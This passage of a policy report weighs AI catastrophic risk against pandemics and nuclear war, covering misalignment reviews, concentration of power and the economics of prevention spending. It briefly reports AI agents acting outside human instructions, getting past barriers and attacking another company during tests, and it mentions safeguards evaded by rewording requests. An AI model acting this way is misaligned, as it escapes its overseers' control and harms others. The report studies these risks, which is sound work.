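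Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right that the models' limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve.

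Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but removed nothing.

### Military decisions and concentrated power

AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling any weapon. It might misread data from radar and satellites, or give leaders a confident recommendation when they have only minutes to decide. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly doubted his warning system's alert. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system's judgement might have accepted it. But AI could also reduce the danger by helping officers recognise false alarms.

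A nuclear war would clearly be very destructive, but there is little public evidence about how much AI adds to the risk of one. Governments keep their nuclear warning and command systems secret, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no section on military uses of AI.

Concentration of power is a slower danger. A ruler who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Similarly, strikes might no longer threaten a company whose AI could replace most workers.

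This argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, and the harm it describes is hard to compare with a pandemic's because lost freedom has no death toll. But people with very different views of AI take it seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the serious risks of AI, though they think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

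### How likely, and how soon

Forecasts of the risk from AI vary widely, but even the lower ones are hard to dismiss because the possible harm is so large. The superforecasters estimated a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so their estimate implies at least 17 million expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true chance might be zero and research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements ruled it out. Nuclear war is different, in their view, because more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

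That distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. Astronomers were right to keep measuring while the estimated chance of impact was 2%, and if the orbit had stayed uncertain, governments would have had reason to plan how to deflect the asteroid. The comparison supports spending on research first, but it depends on research giving an answer in time, which is less certain for AI than for an orbit.

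The second premise also depends on timing, because a law passed in 2027 may have little effect on a danger that arrives in 2090. AI might speed up its own development by doing AI research, and Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If so, governments may have less time than a forecast for 2100 implies.

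### Markets and existing rules

AI companies have some reason to prevent disasters, since a company whose product kills people will lose customers and face lawsuits. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure lowers the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the measure saves the world $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion saves itself only $500 million on average, so its shareholders would be better off if it skipped the measure.

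Competition adds to the problem. Bengio and colleagues found that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks, and that companies have reasons to withhold important information. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were still voluntary.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies tell them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests. Even an inspector with full access to a company would not know exactly what to measure.

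Companies sometimes give up speed for safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of 2026. This is evidence against the third premise, but it isn't strong, because a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again when a rival catches up.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in existing regulators. Companies that make self-driving cars know they can lose their licences, and aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators were slow to deal with social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. AI could present the same difficulty. If a terrorist used several AI models and ordinary websites to make a weapon, investigators might never establish which of them had made the weapon possible. Regulators of cars and aircraft also learn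 from crashes, but learning from a catastrophe would mean suffering enormous harm first.

### What action could achieve

Some useful measures are simple. The AI Security Institute, for example, no longer routinely allows internet access in its hacking tests. Other measures protect people from many dangers at once. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can fix flaws in their computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such measures whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous.

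Developers can also combine safeguards. Suppose three filters stand between an attacker and a dangerous answer, and each fails one time in ten. One attempt in a thousand succeeds if the filters fail independently, but one in ten succeeds if the same trick defeats all three. Bengio and colleagues write that combining safeguards can make AI systems more robust, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps.

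Safeguards give the least protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer can't recall a model after releasing it. This is a reason to act before a dangerous model is published. But governments can also act too early and commit to rules that don't work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The fourth premise is well supported for attacks by people, who need materials and targets that others can protect. It is less certain for loss of control, since nobody has shown that today's methods would restrain a much more capable system.

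The fifth premise is true of some measures but not others. A country can strengthen its own hospitals and power grid without other countries' help, but screening DNA orders does little good if an attacker can buy from a company abroad. Limits on AI itself also depend on other countries, because Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that rivals, especially other states, can match the most advanced models within months. The United States is home to several of the leading companies and could slow the development of such models on its own for a while, but not for long without agreement from China and others.

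### AI compared with the two older dangers

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hazard | Mainly private companies; anyone, in the case of open-weight models | Nature, and some laboratories | Nine governments |
| Whether the harm is intended | In attacks, but not in accidents or loss of control | Usually not | Usually, though a false alarm could start a war |
| Commercial benefit | Very large, from the same models that create the risk | None from the disease | None from using the weapons |
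| Visibility to inspectors | Large data centres are visible; copies of a model are not | Outbreaks become visible as people fall ill; small laboratories are harder to find | Fairly high for enrichment plants and missile sites |
| Speed of change | Months | New diseases can appear at any time, but the basic danger is old | Usually years or decades |
| Past cases | No catastrophe | Several pandemics in the past century | Two cities bombed in 1945; many near misses |

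The lack of past cases weakens the argument the most, because it makes people less sure both that AI could do so much harm and of the odds that it will. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". But scientists had records of earlier pandemics and had warned of another for decades. Hendrycks also compared AI to nuclear weapons before 1945, which is a closer comparison because no bomb had ever gone off. Even then, physicists had a well-tested theory that gave them good reason to expect a bomb would work, while people who worry about losing control of AI have no such theory.

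Unlike a virus, AI has commercial benefits, and strict limits on it could delay new medicines and other gains. Those benefits don't make the danger smaller, but they are a reason to prefer measures that leave useful work alone and to ask for stronger evidence before banning anything.

Whether governments or companies control a dangerous technology matters much more to how its risks should be managed than to whether they deserve priority. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group founded by atomic scientists, points out in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) that governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. The FAS also argues that AI's risks arise from how the technology interacts with institutions and infrastructure, so rules designed to control particular weapons or actors are poorly suited to it. A treaty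 among governments would therefore not be enough unless each government could also control its own companies.

Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Countries can enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no physical bottleneck of this kind, though that goes a little too far for the most advanced models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and need vast numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could in principle find the buildings where these models are trained, but they could not find every copy of a finished model, and the cost of matching a given model's abilities keeps falling.

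The rapid pace of change in AI arguably makes the risk more urgent, because institutions take years to build. It also makes a fixed rule a poor choice, since a limit that covers every dangerous model one year may miss most of them the next. AI also needs several remedies at once, because harm could come from a deliberate attack, an accident, or an AI system working against its developer. Threats of retaliation may deter a government from attacking, and good engineering may prevent an accident, but neither would obviously stop such a system.

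Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe power stations, because an accident does most of its damage at home. That reasoning may apply to a faulty AI system in a hospital, but it applies less well to agents on the internet. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked another company.

### The view of AI as a normal technology

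Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that AI resembles electricity or the internet, powerful technologies that changed society over decades. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity noticeably, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their staff. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Organisations are even slower to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

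If this is right, most of AI's risks will arrive slowly enough for people to notice and correct them. The objection is persuasive about jobs and economic growth. Even *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

The argument is weaker for disasters, because attackers don't have to redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and base their case about misuse on the strength of society's defences instead. They had also argued that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. Yet the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the incidents with Anthropic's models also happened in tests, so none of them depended on customers adopting AI. But Hugging Face contained the attack with its own defences, which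 is how Narayanan and Kapoor think most protection should work.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes nearly every step of their argument. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI research has strict speed limits and that human control can keep an AI system safe even if its goals are wrong. The disagreement over speed, at least, can be tested. If AI systems begin to do most AI research and progress still doesn't accelerate, the case for treating AI as a normal technology will be stronger.

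### Present harms and company motives

Some critics think the world should deal first with the harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on communities, made this case with three co-authors in March 2023, in response to the open letter that called for a six-month pause. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and blamed these harms on the people and companies that deploy AI.

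The evidence for AI's present harms is much better than the evidence for a future catastrophe, and people who suffer those harms need help now. But that doesn't refute any of the five premises. Governments prepare for pandemics while also working to reduce road deaths, which happen every day. In its press release for the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety also called it "crucial" to deal with the harm AI was already doing. Some measures help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, such as making companies report serious incidents and protecting employees who expose wrongdoing.

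The two aims sometimes conflict. Publishing powerful models may weaken the hold of a few large companies, which many critics of present harms would welcome. But it also gives the models to people who might misuse them, and a dangerous system cannot be recalled once it is published. A government has to choose in such cases, and its choice will depend on how seriously it takes the catastrophic risks.

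Other critics distrust the company leaders who issue these warnings. A writer in Undark, a science magazine, asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that these leaders give up much less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm and costs of their current products. A warning that AI could end the world also makes the technology sound impressive, and licensing rules could burden small rivals more than large companies.

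These motives are a good reason to give the company heads' signatures little weight, but they don't explain why retired disarmament officials or academics with no stake in an AI company signed as well. The Undark article also found no obvious path from the AI models of the time to a system that could get round every effort to contain it. The incidents of 2026 make that path easier to imagine, since agents got past some barriers, though not every effort to stop them.

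### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics worry that dramatic warnings draw attention away from ordinary harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich researchers showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and showed others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. They then asked participants how much they worried about different risks.

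Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate ones. In every group, people worried more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The result counts against a simple version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they last read about. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that concern about one risk generally goes along with concern about others. But the participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of coverage. They also measured the opinions of ordinary people, who can worry about two things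 at once, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. To test the objection in those institutions, researchers would have to track whether laws and grants for present harms declined as concern about extinction grew.

### Where the disagreement lies

People disagree much less about misuse than about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor, among the best-known sceptics, call the risk of biological weapons "real" and think governments invest too little in preventing pandemics. They want more international cooperation and more research on AI's risks. They could accept nearly every premise if it were reworded to be about attackers who use AI.

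They still reject the conclusion because they think treating biological attacks as an AI risk would draw effort towards AI companies and away from better defences against disease. If AI only makes existing dangers worse, governments could deal with it through their work on pandemics, cyber security and nuclear weapons, much as the British register does now. AI needs its own place mainly if it brings a danger that work doesn't cover. Loss of control is the clearest candidate, and concentration of power is another.

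The case for a separate priority therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems could escape human control and do enormous harm, and on how soon. In the documented incidents of 2026, AI systems took the first step by acting outside human instructions. It is still disputed whether a future system could go from there to causing a catastrophe, and the best outside reviewers don't trust current tests to give much warning.

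The premise about markets and institutions gets less attention, but people disagree about it almost as much. Those who expect companies and regulators to correct each failure as it appears can accept a high estimate of AI's abilities and still see no need for a new global effort. People who think the first serious failure could be too large to correct will want such an effort even if they consider that failure unlikely.

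## Deciding how much effort each risk deserves

Governments could agree to rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war and still not know how much to spend on each. The ranking is based on how large the dangers are, but a budget also depends on how much further spending would reduce each danger, which may be very little even for the largest.

### The next dollar

Economists approach this question by asking what the next dollar would achieve. Let p(x) be the chance of a disaster after a government has spent x dollars on preventing it, and let L be the loss in dollars if it happens. One more dollar lowers the chance by −p′(x), so it prevents an expected loss of −p′(x) × L. The government should keep spending until

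−p′(x) × L = 1

At that point the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, and any further dollar would prevent less than it costs.

Suppose a country faces a 2% chance of a plague that would cost $10 trillion and a 1% chance of a solar storm that would cost $2 trillion. The expected losses are $200 billion and $20 billion, so the plague is ten times as large a risk. But the country already has good disease surveillance and a stock of vaccines, and another $1 billion would lower the chance of the plague by only 0.005 percentage points, preventing $500 million of expected loss. Nobody has yet protected the power grid, and $1 billion of spare transformers would lower the chance of the storm disaster by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $2 billion of expected loss, so the next billion should go to the grid even though the storm is the smaller risk. If each further billion spent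 on the grid prevents half as much loss as the one before, the second prevents $1 billion and the third only $500 million, so the government should stop after the second.

The value of a measure also depends on what else the government has funded. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give an invented example about engineered diseases. In it, there is a 10% chance that such a disease infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

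### The price of a small risk of death

To apply the rule to disasters that kill people, officials have to measure deaths in dollars. They use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

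Researchers get these figures by asking people directly or by studying their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. US income per head is about $86,000 a year, according to Gilson (2026), so the average American would in theory give up more than a year's income to escape a 1% chance of death. That could be reasonable, because the payment protects perhaps forty years of remaining life and could be spread over a decade or two. But the $10 million figure comes from choices about very small risks, and this calculation applies it to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove one very small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to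 remove a hundred of them.

### Jones on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used this arithmetic to estimate how much the United States should spend on making AI safer. He modelled a disaster that either kills everyone at the end of a decade or never happens, and he counted only the lives of people alive today. In his main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Unlimited spending could lower it to 0.5%, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would lower it to 0.75%.

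Jones found that the best level of spending in this case was 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level fell to 8.3% if the initial risk was only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. Because these inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about two-thirds of the simulations it was at least 1%, which is more than $310 billion a year. In the remaining third, it was usually zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

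Jones supported these large numbers by comparing them with the US response to COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

However, his main result is hard to reconcile with the value of a statistical life he started from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of income, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost. The model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

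A result from computer security also suggests that the figure is too high. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2002 finding by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. The same ceiling applies to the kind of curve Jones used, in which each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction of the remaining removable risk. In his main case the removable risk is 0.5%, and removing it is worth $50,000 per person, so the ceiling is about $18,500 per person over the decade.

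Jones also gave a simpler estimate. He assumed that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, and that a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180 gives 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion. This is far below his headline figures but still hundreds of times what the world appears to spend on the problem. The estimate depends on his assumption about how much spending lowers the risk, for which he had no data.

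*The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates that society should be willing to give up a large share of consumption, at least 10% each year, to avoid an AI catastrophe, even when the probabilities of disaster in its model are set at 1%. But this is the maximum people would pay, every year forever, for both complete safety and the benefits of an AI boom. No government can buy complete safety, so the figure is an upper limit on a sensible budget.

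### Shulman and Thornley on the whole group

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley asked whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments already use for road safety, would justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Many philosophers argue for such spending because a vast number of people might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley thought this argument went too far, because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

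They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They used Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

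Next they put together a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
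2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit arrives at the end of the decade, so they discounted it at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07¹⁰ gives $646 billion.

The package is worth more than it costs, even on these cautious assumptions and counting only people in the United States. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley's best guess was that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points, not 0.1. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

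Their budget also shows that a risk's rank is a poor guide to how much to spend on it. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimates, but for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs they itemised. Nuclear measures get about the same. They considered pandemics the least likely of the three, but nearly all the rest goes to them because the available measures are expensive. Monitoring wastewater across the United States alone would cost about $122 billion over the decade.

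The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defended only as "a low bar". The package would break even at about 0.06 points, or roughly 3% of the risk they started from. That seems achievable if the risk is 1.85% per decade, but if it is ten times smaller, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Even if the package as a whole is worth its cost, the last $50 billion of it might not be.

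The case is strongest for pandemics because, unlike with AI, the benefit of prevention can be calculated without guessing about unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

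### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A measure can be worthwhile on its own but not after a government has paid for several others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) demonstrates this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented. Each would halve the consumption of everyone alive then. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date.

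Consumption today is 1, and welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption. With this formula, a loss hurts more when people are already poor. The three choices come out as follows:

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −1.54 − 3.08 = −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −2.37 − 2.37 = −4.73 |

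The best choice is to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though they are identical. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, and doing so costs 35%, so each measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But after paying to prevent one, they are poorer and have less to fear. They would then give up at most 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which still costs 35%.

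Martin and Pindyck turned this into a general rule that the benefits add but the costs multiply. If a government has already decided to prevent one catastrophe, preventing a second is worthwhile only if its ratio of benefit to cost exceeds 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of preventing the first, measured in welfare. With several catastrophes, starting with the best project and working down the list can give the wrong answer, so the government has to compare every possible combination.

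They applied the rule to seven dangers, which did not include AI, using rough and partly subjective estimates of how often each would strike, how much harm it would do and what prevention would cost. In every case the benefit of prevention was greater than the cost. With a moderate dislike of risk, the best policy was to prevent a severe viral epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a stronger dislike of risk, the best policy also prevented a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. A climate catastrophe was unlikely in their model but very damaging, and people who strongly dislike risk care most about the worst outcomes.

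How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the budgets. In their moderate case, preventing the viral epidemic raised the benefit-cost ratio required of the next project from 1 to about 1.19. That would rule out a measure that barely breaks even, but not one worth five times its cost, as Shulman and Thornley believe theirs is. But a government that accepted a figure of 8% or 10% of GDP for AI alone, then did the same calculation separately for pandemics and nuclear war, could commit itself to far more than its people would want to pay for all three.

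### Guessed probabilities and unknown effects

All these results are only as reliable as the probability estimates behind them, but errors in those estimates matter much less for small budgets than for large ones. Shulman and Thornley allowed $10 billion for AI over ten years. On their cautious assumptions, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade. On that low estimate, the programme would have to remove about 3% of the risk to break even. Even a sceptic could accept a budget of this size, though not one of $300 billion a year.

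The objection that nobody knows what spending on AI safety achieves is harder to answer. Health officials know roughly how many infections a vaccine prevents. For AI, Jones let the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate vary from 0% to 99%, which amounts to saying he did not know. He told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but said it was "way bigger" than current spending.

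In his main case, even the first dollar spent on AI safety prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, once all ten years of spending are counted. But that result depends on the assumption that removing half of the removable risk costs about $31 trillion. The first few billion dollars would probably reduce risk by much more per dollar than that average, since a new field usually has cheap, useful work that nobody has funded. That money might also achieve nothing, if no known method works on much more capable systems or if companies ignore what researchers find.

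This uncertainty is a reason to increase spending in stages and check results along the way. Governments can't learn which methods work without spending some money first, and they can stop funding any that prove useless.

### Discounting and people not yet born

Economists usually count a benefit in the distant future as worth less than the same benefit today. The choice of discount rate makes a modest difference over ten years but a large one over fifty. At a 3% rate, $1 million of benefit fifty years from now is worth about $228,000 today, but at 7% it is worth only about $34,000. A government that uses 7% will spend much less on a danger expected in the 2070s than one that uses 3%, even if both consider it equally likely and deadly.

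There is a good argument for discounting money, because money invested today will grow. Discounting lives is harder to defend, since a death in 2076 is no less bad for the person who dies than a death today. Regulators discount both, partly because people prefer to receive benefits sooner.

How we count people who do not yet exist matters even more. When Jones added one future generation the size of today's population, the best level of spending in his main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting thousands of generations would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley avoid this by counting future people only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things that mainly help the distant future, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild.

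### Thorstad's criticisms

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but still thinks the usual estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are far too high. He examines a well-known claim by fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, there could be about 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

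Thorstad replied that achieving this tiny reduction would be an enormous task. Humanity gets the benefit only if it survives for ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so requires the risk of extinction to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15–20%, so the reduction would mean cutting that risk by a factor of almost 100,000 and keeping it that low.

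He also objected that analysts often consider one danger as if it were the only one. Saving humanity from a plague is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. On average, humanity can expect to survive only about four more full centuries if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, compared with 99 if the risk is 1%.

Thorstad reworked a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its current level. One of that study's three estimates changes as follows:

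| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% per century | $7,100–20,000 |
| The same, and the programme lowers the risk only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. On the revised figures, a donor would save more years of life by giving to them instead. But rich governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the programme could still be worth funding by their usual standard.

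In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who believe humanity faces high risks should, across a range of assumptions, place less value on reducing any one of them. This seems to contradict Martin and Pindyck, who found that a second danger makes people willing to pay more to prevent the first. The results differ because the second danger in Martin and Pindyck's model leaves survivors poorer, so a further loss hurts them more, while in Thorstad's it leaves nobody to benefit from preventing the first.

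His opponents reply that the risk may be high now but will soon fall to a very low level, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technologies. Surviving this century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the evidence for it is poor. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to his work, argues that nobody should be very confident that humanity will or won't survive for a billion years, and that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year.

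Thorstad's criticisms are strong against claims that preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice. They hardly affect Shulman and Thornley's case, which rests mainly on benefits to people alive today, who would gain from surviving the next decade whatever happens in the far future. Thorstad also accepts that reducing these risks may be valuable, though perhaps not "astronomically so".

### What governments spend

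Nuclear inspections have the clearest budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to verification, or about two euro cents for each person in the world, out of an operational budget of €436.1 million. The rest pays for work such as nuclear safety, cancer care and administration.

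The IAEA's member states rejected a proposal to raise its budget in line with inflation, although the agency was inspecting a record amount of nuclear material. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, noted in May that the draft budget update for 2027 again left out the inflation adjustment, which amounts to a second cut of 3.8% in real terms.

Even the approved money doesn't always arrive. An EU statement on the agency's accounts for 2025 put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for the year. In June 2026 the agency's director general warned that it had money to operate only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors. Nuclear inspectors have no guarantee of steady funding, even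 though few governments would deny that nuclear weapons are a global priority.

Spending on pandemics is larger and harder to separate from ordinary health care. Shulman and Thornley say that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, that this spending had not increased much since COVID-19, and that much of it was poorly suited to the most extreme threats. The World Health Organization's members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, but that money also pays for work on tobacco and childhood vaccination, among other things.

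Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. DT Next reports that actual spending is 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If the justified amount is 1% of US GDP, actual spending is about $93 million, which is consistent with the first estimate. Both figures are probably too low by now. The first relies on an estimate for 2020, and in 2023 Britain alone gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The total also depends on what counts as safety work. A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests both reduces risk and improves its product, so the cost could be counted as either safety work or product development.

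| Danger | Spending | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | €171.4 million a year | 2026–27 | IAEA inspections worldwide |
| Pandemics | About $3 billion | 2019 | US government biosecurity |
| AI | Under $100 million a year | Based on a 2020 estimate | Work worldwide on catastrophic risk |

These sums don't show that governments care 30 times as much about pandemics as about AI. The pandemic figure covers one country's laboratories, stockpiles and staff, while the nuclear figure covers one international inspectorate and leaves out diplomacy, arms control and warhead security. Vaccines and inspectors may also cost more than software tests. A new field may have too few trained people to use a large budget well, so a sudden tenfold increase could waste money even if the danger justified spending that much.

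Spending on AI safety is tiny compared with almost any serious estimate of the harm AI could do, so some cheap and useful work probably remains unfunded. For deciding where the next dollar should go, that matters more than whether AI ranks above or below nuclear war. To decide how much to spend, a finance minister would need to know how much risk the last $100 million removed, and no one has published a convincing answer for AI.

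## Getting a risk onto the international agenda

A finance minister can decide how much one country spends on a danger, but if the danger crosses borders, other governments have to act too, and someone must first persuade them to discuss it. Leaders are already raising AI at the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

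AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, or about two-thirds, in an earlier UN count, up from five statements four years before, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither figure shows how many governments fear a catastrophe, because the total could include both leaders worried about losing control of AI and leaders worried about being unable to afford it.

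### Who can raise a risk

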